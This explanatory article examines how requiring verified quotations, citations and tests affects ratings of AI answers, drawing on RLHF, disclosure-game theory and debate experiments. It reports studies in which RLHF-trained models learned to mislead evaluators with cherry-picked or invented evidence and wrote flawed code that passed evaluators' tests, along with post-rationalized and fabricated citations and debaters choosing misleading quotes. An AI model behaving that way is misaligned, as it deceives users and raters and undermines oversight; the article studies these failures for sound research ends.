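# Requiring checkable evidence in rated AI answers: verified quotations, citations and tests

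## What raters check, and what each check shows

AI companies train chatbots and research assistants partly on ratings. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, scores an answer or picks the better of two. Training then favours the answers raters like, which are sometimes wrong. One remedy is to give a claim credit only if it comes with evidence that someone other than its author can test, such as a quotation, a link or code that runs. How much this helps depends on what passing a check shows, which is often less than it seems. A claim can be false even if its link opens and its quotation is genuine.

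### How ratings become a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

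No step in this loop measures truth directly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correctness, which developers want; the human rating, which they can collect, usually from people under time pressure; and the training reward, which automatically imitates the human rating. Training increases the reward, but correctness rises with it only as far as raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Where they can't, a model can get a higher reward by arguing more persuasively.

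Wen and colleagues tested this with a small model that answered questions about long passages. Human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. After RLHF with a reward model built from public preference votes, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Feedback from the evaluators suggested that the model had learned, among other things, to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. The model is old and weak by today's standards, but the raters' difficulty doesn't depend on that, because three minutes is too short to read a long passage and find what an argument left out.

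### The rule and its three forms

A quotation is the simplest evidence to check. The model copies a passage from a named source, and a program compares the copy with the source word for word. In GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind, software guaranteed that each quote was verbatim, and human raters judged whether it supported the answer (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Some debate experiments, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, use a similar string-matching tool.

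A link points to a whole page, so the reader has to find the relevant part. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checks links in stages. A program tests whether the page opens. A language model then judges whether the page is on the topic of the sentence that cites it, and whether it supports the facts in that sentence.

An executable test is code that a computer runs to check whether a program does what its author claims. The result doesn't depend on anyone finding the answer persuasive, but it covers only the cases in the test. In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model produced partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators wrote.

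Programs can reliably check whether two strings match, whether a page loads, and whether code runs. A human or a model has to judge what a passage means, and both make mistakes.

### One claim, step by step

In a made-up example, a user asks whether a new heart drug saves lives, and a model answers, "The drug cut deaths by 20%." The model links to a trial report and quotes one sentence from it: "Among patients over 75, deaths were 20% lower with treatment." In the trial, 80 of 400 treated patients over 75 died, against 100 of 400 untreated ones. Among younger patients, 120 of 1,600 treated patients died, against 100 of 1,600 untreated ones. Overall, 200 of 2,000 patients died in each group, so the drug made no difference to total deaths.

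| Question | Who usually checks | Result for the drug claim |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Program | Pass |
| Are the quoted words in it? | Program | Pass |
| Is it on the topic? | Model or person | Pass |
| Does it support the whole claim? | Model or person | Fail |
| Does it represent the rest of the evidence? | Model or person who reads beyond the quote | Fail |
| Is the claim true? | Someone with evidence beyond the citation | False, if the trial is right |

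Checking that a reference exists means looking up the whole record, because a fake one can be made almost entirely of real parts. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a hallucinated citation as a plausible reference for which no authoritative source matches all the essential details: title, authors, link, venue and year. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes model-fabricated references that combined real-sounding surnames from a field into author lists that fit no paper, and paired respectable journals with titles they never published. Even models given real search results fabricated 3–13% of their web addresses, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

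The drug claim passes this step. It also passes the quotation check, because the sentence about patients over 75 is in the report. If the model had made the sentence up, the comparison would have failed, and a rater who trusts only matched quotes would have given it no credit, without knowing any medicine or opening the report. Menick and colleagues went further by constraining GopherCite so that, while quoting, it could produce only text from the retrieved document. A fact-checking protocol in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires each quote to be one unbroken span and forbids ellipses, which could join two harmless fragments into a sentence the source does not contain.

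Fabricated support consists of invented sources and invented quotations, and exact matching is a strong defence against invented quotations. But the matching program would have passed any other sentence from the trial report, including one giving the overall death count. The result doesn't depend on which sentence the model chose or whether the model understood it, so a rater would be wrong to treat a match as a sign that the claim is sound.

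The topic check adds little here. The claim passes because the report concerns the right drug and outcome. Real systems also do better on this check than on the check on facts. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its citations were on topic, but only 47.7% passed the check on facts.

The drug claim fails the check for support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test, in which the rater puts "according to" and the source in front of the statement and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree. "According to this passage, the drug cut deaths by 20%" fails because the passage covers only patients over 75. This is an unsupported citation, meaning that the source is real but does not back the claim. It is a different failure from fabricated support, and confirming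 that the reference exists will not reveal it.

In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) would call the drug example an over-generalization, a claim broader than the specific finding in the source justifies. They use a separate category, partial evidence, for cases where the source supports part of a claim and gives no way to judge the rest. If the model had added that the drug also shortened hospital stays, which the cited passage did not mention, that would be partial evidence. The eight language models they tested had trouble naming either error, though they were much better at noticing that a citation was wrong.

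People make these errors too. Liu and colleagues cite a systematic review of medical journals that put the total rate of quotation errors at 25.4% and the rate of major errors at 11.9%. Models may still be more prone than people to overgeneralizing. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), which tested models that are now old, found that the odds of a summary of a medical article containing a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high for models as for human writers.

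Now suppose the model corrects its claim to "The drug cut deaths by 20% in patients over 75." The quotation supports the whole sentence, and most raters would accept it. A reader would still think well of a drug that did not reduce deaths overall. Selective quotation like this can pass even a perfect support check. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives model judges a separate verdict, "conflicting", for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression, and finds that the judges use it too rarely.

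Catching selective quotation requires reading what the model did not quote. Menick and colleagues describe a study that looks convincing until one learns that several others failed to replicate it. They suggest having a second, adversarial agent look for evidence against the claim. The fact-checking protocol with unbroken quotes similarly assigns one examiner to look for counterevidence and missing qualifiers. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called contradiction transparency, which is the share of conflicts among its sources that a system reports. A system that reports one of four conflicts scores 25%. The measure covers only sources the system retrieved, so failing to find a contrary trial would not lower the system's score.

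Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. The trial might contain a data error, which an accurate summary would repeat. Or larger trials might show that the drug does cut deaths by 20%, in which case the model's original claim would be true even though its citation doesn't support it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately separate support from truth and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

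Menick and colleagues told raters that the evidence must convince them the whole answer was true, and that an answer they knew to be false was not supported. Even so, when GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Requiring a quote contributes to the problem, because the false answer can quote the slogan, while a truthful one has nothing to quote if no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow.

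### Citation precision and recall

Evaluators usually score a whole answer by counting citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim.

Take an answer of four sentences, each making one claim, with five citations in all. The first sentence has two citations, and each supports it completely. The second has one, which covers only patients over 75 when the sentence is about everybody. The third has two citations, each backing a different half of the sentence. The fourth has none. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. The half-supporting citations on the third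 sentence earn credit because together they cover all of it and neither does so alone. The citation on the second sentence earns none, since nothing supplies the missing part. Evaluators often combine the two figures as a harmonic mean, F1:

2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

Measuring both recall and precision makes each harder to game. A system could get high recall but very low precision by citing every page on the web for every sentence, or high precision but low recall by giving one accurate citation and leaving every other sentence uncited.

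The scores also depend on which sentences need a citation. Liu, Zhang and Liang require one for practically every statement about the outside world, including "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) first tests whether a sentence needs a citation. If the uncited fourth sentence were "The heart pumps blood" and the evaluator excused it, recall would rise to 2/3 with no change in the answer. Under either convention, both measures assess only support, so an answer built from selective quotations could score 100% on each.

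### Whether the model used the source

None of these checks shows how the model arrived at its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. A model might read "Berlin" in a document and cite it, or it might produce "Berlin" from memory and then attach a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, and the citation is correct. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it.

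A rater who only wants to know whether a source backs a claim can ignore whether the model took its answer from the source or picked the source because it agreed with the answer. The difference matters when the rater takes the citation as a reason to think the model got its answer by reading, because a source picked for agreeing with the answer adds less confidence than one the answer came from.

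Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory instead of from retrieved passages. They replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original date instead of the false one had relied on memory. Across six fairly small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. For one model, the share rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of their answers from memory. A standard program for checking support did no better than chance at telling those answers from answers based on the passages.

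Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tried to change which source a model cited without changing the facts. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. They copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. This happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and with 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did no better.

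Models may choose citations in a fairly crude way. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traces citation decisions inside one eight-billion-parameter model and finds that they depend heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. In both experiments, the researchers had to edit the documents and rerun the model to find the problem, which a rater looking at a finished answer cannot do.

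## What theory predicts when a judge trusts only verifiable evidence

A program that matches quotations can stop a model from inventing them, but the model still chooses which genuine passages to show. Economists have studied this situation since around 1980 in what they call disclosure games or persuasion games, usually with a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The seller can stay silent or tell part of the truth, but can't lie, because the buyer can check every statement. The best-known result is that hiding bad evidence doesn't work under certain conditions. Those conditions are demanding, though, and someone rating an AI answer often doesn't meet them.

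### Why silence gives a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of apples in a closed box. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can print any true statement on the box, such as "at least three apples", or print nothing.

Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that buyers at first pay for 50 apples, the average, when a box is unlabelled. Sellers with more than 50 then do better by labelling their boxes. That leaves 50 apples or fewer in the unlabelled boxes, about 25 on average, and buyers who realize this pay for only 25. Now sellers with 26 to 50 apples gain by labelling too, and the average for the rest falls again. This continues until buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty. Buyers treat vague labels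 the same way, taking "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman's buyers don't need any experience with the seller, since they can work this out by asking who would gain from saying nothing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a seller with many pieces of data. A seller can always disclose everything, so no seller will make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. For every possible set of data, then:

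E[quality | report] ≥ E[quality | all the data]

Buyers who understand the seller's strategy judge quality correctly on average, so both sides of this inequality have the same average, the product's average quality. If the left side were ever larger, its average would be larger too. The two sides must be equal, so the report leaves out nothing that matters to the buyer.

A rater who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would assume that every passage missing from an answer counts against that answer, so a model could not improve its rating by leaving passages out.

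### What the argument needs

Unravelling requires the judge to know what evidence could exist. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying a seller whose amount of evidence is unknown, but leaves that case open. Suppose, for example, that a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the seller has a test result half the time. Sellers with good results show them. Half of all sellers are silent because they have no result, and another quarter because their result is bad. A third of the silent sellers therefore have good products, so a seller with a bad result looks better by hiding it. A rater who relies on quote matching is in a similar position to the buyer, because a model that quotes no counterevidence may have found none or may have left it out.

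The judge must also be suspicious when evidence is missing. If buyers kept paying for 50 apples whenever a box was blank, sellers with fewer than 50 would leave their boxes blank, and buyers would overpay by about 25 apples a box. Likewise, training on ratings gives a model no incentive to supply evidence if raters don't mark answers down for lacking it. Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the seller reports nothing useful, so neither gains by changing alone. He dismisses it as unnatural because a buyer wouldn't ignore precise information, but it seems more plausible for hurried raters who never open a link.

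Finally, disclosure must be free. If labelling a box costs as much as ten apples are worth, a seller with 20 apples is left with the value of only ten after labelling. Blank boxes holding 0 to 20 apples also sell for the value of ten on average, so sellers with fewer than 20 leave their boxes blank. Grossman considers the extreme case, where disclosure costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products. Nobody discloses, every product sells at the same price, and sellers of good products can't distinguish themselves, which economists call the "lemons" problem.

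Understanding evidence also takes the reader's time. Grossman's example is a doctor who could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient years of medical training. Where evidence is impractical, he suggests a warranty, such as a lawyer's offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. The equivalent for an AI answer would be a penalty if it turned out to be wrong, but someone would eventually have to discover the error.

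### Three quotes out of ten

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of the seller's data. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that any unreported item is no better than the worst reported one. A rater reading an answer with three quotes is in much the same position as this buyer.

Suppose a text has ten relevant passages. Each one favours a given answer with probability 0.7 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, independently of the others. Before seeing any of them, the judge thinks the answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

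If the judge draws three passages at random and all three favour the answer, the evidence is strong. The chance of this is 0.7³ = 0.343 for a right answer and 0.3³ = 0.027 for a wrong one. The ratio gives odds of about 12.7 to 1 that the answer is right, or a probability of 12.7/13.7 ≈ 93%.

Now suppose an advocate for the answer picks the three passages. The judge learns only that the text has at least three favourable passages. If p is the chance that any one passage is favourable, the chance of that is:

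P(at least 3) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

This comes to 99.8% for a right answer and 61.7% for a wrong one. The odds that the answer is right fall to about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%, even though every quote is genuine.

| What the judge learns | Chance if right | Chance if wrong | Odds that it is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages drawn at random are all favourable | 34.3% | 2.7% | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
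| An advocate can find three favourable passages | 99.8% | 61.7% | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| An advocate can find five favourable passages | 95.3% | 15.0% | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| Exactly three of the ten are favourable | 0.9% | 26.7% | 1 to 30 | 3% |

The last row shows what a judge should conclude when unravelling works. If the advocate could have shown more passages with no extra effort or penalty but stopped at three, the judge should infer that there were only three. The same three quotes can therefore leave the judge anywhere from 3% to 93% confident, depending on how they were chosen and what the advocate was free to add.

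A judge who accepts the answer only if the advocate produces five quotes is right about 90% of the time. A judge who read all ten passages and sided with the majority would do no better. Requiring seven quotes would raise the odds that an accepted answer is right to about 61 to 1, but the judge would reject 35% of right answers because the advocate could not produce seven.

All of this depends on knowing how many passages there are. In a text with thirty, an advocate for a wrong answer could find five favourable ones 97% of the time, so five quotes would leave the judge only about 51% confident. A model that searches the whole web has far more than thirty passages to choose from. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the passages are independent, since five articles that repeat the same press release are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

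### What an opponent adds

An opposing advocate can supply the passages that the first one left out. In the earlier example of a text with ten passages, suppose each passage favours one of the two answers and each advocate may show up to five. If seven passages favour the first answer, its advocate shows five and the opponent can find only three. A judge who sides with whoever shows more quotes will be right as often as if they had read the whole text. The judge doesn't need to know how many passages the text contains or to be suspicious of either advocate.

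This no longer works under a tighter limit. If each advocate may show only three quotes, both can show three whenever the text has between three and seven passages on each side, which happens 62% of the time. The judge then learns nothing from the quotes, because both sides have shown the same number.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude more generally that a sophisticated judge who knows the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition between them. Competition isn't generally enough for a judge without those advantages, but it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the judge then needs less knowledge and sophistication. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, find that speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little when the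 judge knows only that their preferences conflict.

However, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that an extra party can leave the judge worse off when disclosure is costly, because each party may disclose less if another might disclose instead. Opposition is also a poor substitute for checking. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, finds that when two fully informed opponents can misreport the facts at a cost, the judge learns only part of what they know.

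### Checking one fact out of two

Sometimes the judge can check only some of the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give the example of a job applicant who describes two previous jobs to an employer with time to call only one of the old bosses. Suppose performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire anyone whose two scores add up to at least 1.

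An employer who ignores what the applicant says can call the first boss and hire if that boss's score is at least 1/2. This gives the wrong result a quarter of the time. Letting the applicant choose which boss to call, and hiring if the score is at least 2/3, cuts the error rate to one in six. This rule still turns away a deserving applicant with two scores of 0.6 and hires an undeserving one with 0.7 and 0.1.

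Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. Suppose one applicant deserves the job and has two scores of 0.6, while two others don't deserve it and have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, in opposite orders. When the deserving applicant reports their scores, the employer either wrongly rejects them or hires them after confirming at most one score. If the employer hires them, at least one of the undeserving applicants could make the same claim and pass the same check. The chances of a mistake with these three people must therefore add up to at least 1. Combining such groups of three across all possible scores gives a minimum error rate of one in six. Whatever the probabilities, the best rule for two facts and one check is wrong no more than a third of the time.

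Sometimes it is better for the judge to choose at random what to check than to let the speaker choose. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. Neither testimony alone shows a contradiction, so the lawyer should have to state what both witnesses said before the judge picks one at random to investigate. If each testimony has three equally likely versions, the judge decides wrongly one time in six under this rule, compared with two times in nine under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

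Both results bear on a rater who has time to open only one of an answer's links. If one strong source could establish the claim, the rater can let the model choose the link and demand strong support from it. If the claim depends on several sources together, checking one at random after the model has committed to all of them is likely to work better. In Glazer and Rubinstein's theory, the listener can penalize a liar only by refusing the request. A training program could impose a larger penalty for a false citation, which should make lying less attractive.

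### The premise of AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the idea of opposed advocates to AI systems that know more than their judge. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most true and useful things, and that model wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, models trained to win should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

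They illustrate it with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, too many for the judge to count by hand. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about twenty rounds, Alice and Bob disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing power who reads one side's proof can settle problems in a class called NP. With perfect play, debate extends this to PSPACE, which contains NP and is thought to be much larger.

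Debate, like disclosure games, assumes that evidence can't be forged. Irving and colleagues note that debating a coin flip is useless if the coin is never revealed. Debate and disclosure games also assume that the parties' interests are opposed and that silence counts against the silent party. In an informal game, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, the judge can assume she is telling the truth.

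They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. One program argued for the right digit and another, the liar, argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and reached the right verdict on 88.9% when the debaters chose the six. Its accuracy in debates fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could change its claim during the debate.

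Debate is easier for the judge than unravelling, because the judge doesn't need to know what evidence is missing as long as the opponent does. But the opponent has more to do, because they have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) call this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In earlier debate protocols that broke a question into parts, a liar could, with little computing, construct an argument whose flaw an honest opponent could find only by solving an intractable problem. Their new protocol lets the honest side win with about as much computing as the liar uses, provided that certain stability assumptions hold. It guarantees a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which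 honesty is the best policy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does.

A debater can quote selectively even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with any of several sets of true claims, and can choose the set that also pushes the judge towards some other belief. In the formal debate they analyse, a debater can bias its estimates slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and so convey information about an unrelated matter that can build up from round to round. Checking for consistent bias across rounds reduces the problem but gives the judge more work.

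### What the theory can't show about real judges

In most of these theories, the judge is an ideal reasoner who knows the relevant probabilities, works out what each party would gain by hiding something, and never misreads a passage. A real rater who sees three good quotes may well treat them as a random sample, and so be 93% confident when 62% is justified. In *Why Lying Pays*, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2005) ran experiments in which some senders had a reason to misrepresent themselves and mostly did so, yet receivers tended to believe them. Their messages couldn't be checked, so this is only indirect evidence about quotes, but it suggests that people aren't readily suspicious.

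Irving and colleagues have similar worries about debate. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a judge may keep believing an emotionally convincing point even after the opponent shows that the debater who made it misled them elsewhere. The proof about PSPACE avoids these problems by replacing the person with an algorithm. Irving and colleagues take the proof to mean that above some level of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by how capable the debaters are. We can only find out whether people, or the AI models that now often judge in their place, are above that level by measuring how often they reach the right verdict.

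## Experiments with debates judged on verified quotes

Experimenters who want to measure how often judges reach the right verdict need a question whose answer the experimenters know and a judge who knows less than the advocates. Most hide a text from the judge and let the advocates show short, verified quotes from it. Judges then usually reach the right verdict much more often with two opposing advocates than with one. This benefit shrinks or disappears when the judge can read the text, or when the advocates reason better than the judge but are no better informed.

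### From hidden pixels to hidden stories

The forerunner of these experiments was a digit game by Irving and colleagues, in which an honest program and a lying one revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that couldn't see the rest. AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so the experiment gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of more ability. The judge was trained on randomly chosen pixels, so it treated selected evidence as a fair sample, as a naive rater might. Even so, when the liar had to name a digit in advance, the honest program won 85.2% of games with only four pixels, nearly as many as with six. The judge alone identified 48.2% of digits from four random pixels. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge alone had ten digits to choose from and in a debate it had only two, which favored the honest program. The experiment also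 favored the liar by letting it try all nine wrong digits and counting the game as its win if any of them worked.

With six pixels, liars succeeded mostly on two digits, where it was fairly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink. Quotations have a similar weakness, since it is much harder to show by quoting that a story never mentions something than to show that it does.

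Early experiments with text found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people two opposing arguments with supporting snippets from a long passage. The readers had a time limit but could open the whole passage, and the arguments didn't make them more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counterarguments, but judges did best when they saw no arguments.

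Later experiments withhold the passage from the judge. Most use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, especially its questions about old science-fiction stories, which few judges will have read. The experimenters keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign a debater to each. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only what they write and quote.

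In this design a dishonest debater could make up passages, so the judge needs a way to tell which quotations are genuine. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had debaters mark each quotation so that a program could search the story for it and label it verified or unverified. The judge's instructions were to trust only verified quotes. The program labelled a quotation unverified whether the debater had invented it or made an innocent mistake in copying it.

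In these very short debates, each debater, a version of Anthropic's Claude 2, wrote one argument without seeing the other side's. The judge model chose the correct answer 73.1% of the time before training and 77.7% after. The training taught the debaters to win and the judge to pick right answers. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time, so the debates helped, but not by much.

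### Two debaters or one consultant

To test whether the opponent matters, experimenters compare debate not only with no help but also with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the rater hears from only one expert, who may be defending a false answer.

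Their experts were people, many from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software certified as verbatim. A consultant got twice as much, which made the limits per round the same under both protocols. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the quotations from one round could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story.

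Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Judges saw more verified text in the consultancies, where the consultant revealed 5.8% of the story on average, than in the debates, where the two debaters together revealed 3.5%. The extra text evidently didn't make up for having no opponent to challenge the consultant's choice of quotes. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed fewer quotes because a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

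The judges also had to say how sure they were. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Anyone who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they would have scored better by ignoring the consultant and saying 50%. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this. Overconfidence also costs a lot under this formula, since a judge who is 95% sure of a wrong answer loses 4.3 points.

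When Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story and often repeated quotes it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who did better when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Experiments with models like this can make a protocol look safe only because the dishonest side is bad at deception.

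The comparison between human debaters and human consultants has weaknesses too. The consultancies began months after the first debates, and the mix of participants changed in between. The difference of ten percentage points is only just statistically significant.

### The largest experiment on hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old, wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This is a little like training on ratings, because it favours whatever persuades someone who can't see the evidence.

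The quotation program converts the quote and the story to lowercase, removes punctuation and looks for an exact match. It therefore accepts a quote with a missing comma, but it would also verify some misleading quotes. If a character in a story asked "You killed him?", a debater could quote it as "You killed him." and get the verified label. A debater could also start a quotation just after the words "It isn't true that". The opposing debater is responsible for catching these tricks.

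Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Consultants had up to 300 words per argument, so the experts' arguments totalled at most 900 words under either protocol. The limits mattered because model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. In the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Help available to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
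|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | About 89% or more | 92.5% |

The figure for humans with no help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, and the figure for humans who read the story comes from the people who originally tested the dataset. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same questions and judges.

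The experts had the quotation tool in both debate and consultancy. With a consultant, the model judge was right only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so verified quotes presented with only one side's arguments barely helped it. Adding an opponent with access to the same story raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points. Consultancy helped human judges much more than it helped the model, but they too were more accurate with an opponent.

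Selecting for more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, but selecting for more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because consultants arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotes and fewer fake ones. If the debate result held up in training, a developer who didn't know the right answers could still get more accurate verdicts by rewarding a model for winning debates. However, Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

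Letting human judges question the debaters didn't change their accuracy. Extra rounds didn't make model judges more accurate either, and weaker models became less accurate after the second round. This doesn't fit well with the theory of debate, in which much of the benefit comes from exposing flaws in the other side's case. On these stories, most of the useful information seems to come out early in the debate.

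Human judges, on the other hand, were more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues threw out debate verdicts in which judges were less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. A developer collecting ratings could use either method, but would end up with fewer ratings under the first and have to pay more people under the second.

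### How much the quotes contributed

Debate and consultancy both allowed verified quotes, so comparing them can't isolate the quotes' effect. Khan and colleagues therefore ran each protocol in three versions with a GPT-4-Turbo judge: the experts could write arguments without the quotation system, show only quotes, or do both, as in the main experiment.

Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotes, much less accurate when they saw both quotes and arguments, and least accurate when they saw only arguments. The order was the same in debate and consultancy. With arguments alone, there was no check on quotations, so whoever argued for the wrong answer could lie more easily. Adding arguments to the quotes let the wrong side explain away the evidence or connect genuine passages into a false account, and this hurt accuracy more than the right side's explanations helped it.

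This is the most direct experimental evidence for telling a judge to trust only what a program has verified, and it even suggests hiding the argument from the judge. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because arguments are more natural for human readers. They tested the quotes-only version on a model judge. People may depend more on explanation, although 81% of the human judges who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotes. Quotes alone also suit QuALITY unusually well, because a few passages are often enough to answer a question.

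A verified label helps only if the judge uses it. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to trust them. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by relabelling one side's verified quotes as unverified in finished debates. With the original instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side's quotes they relabelled, so a fabricated quote would have persuaded the judge about as well as a real one.

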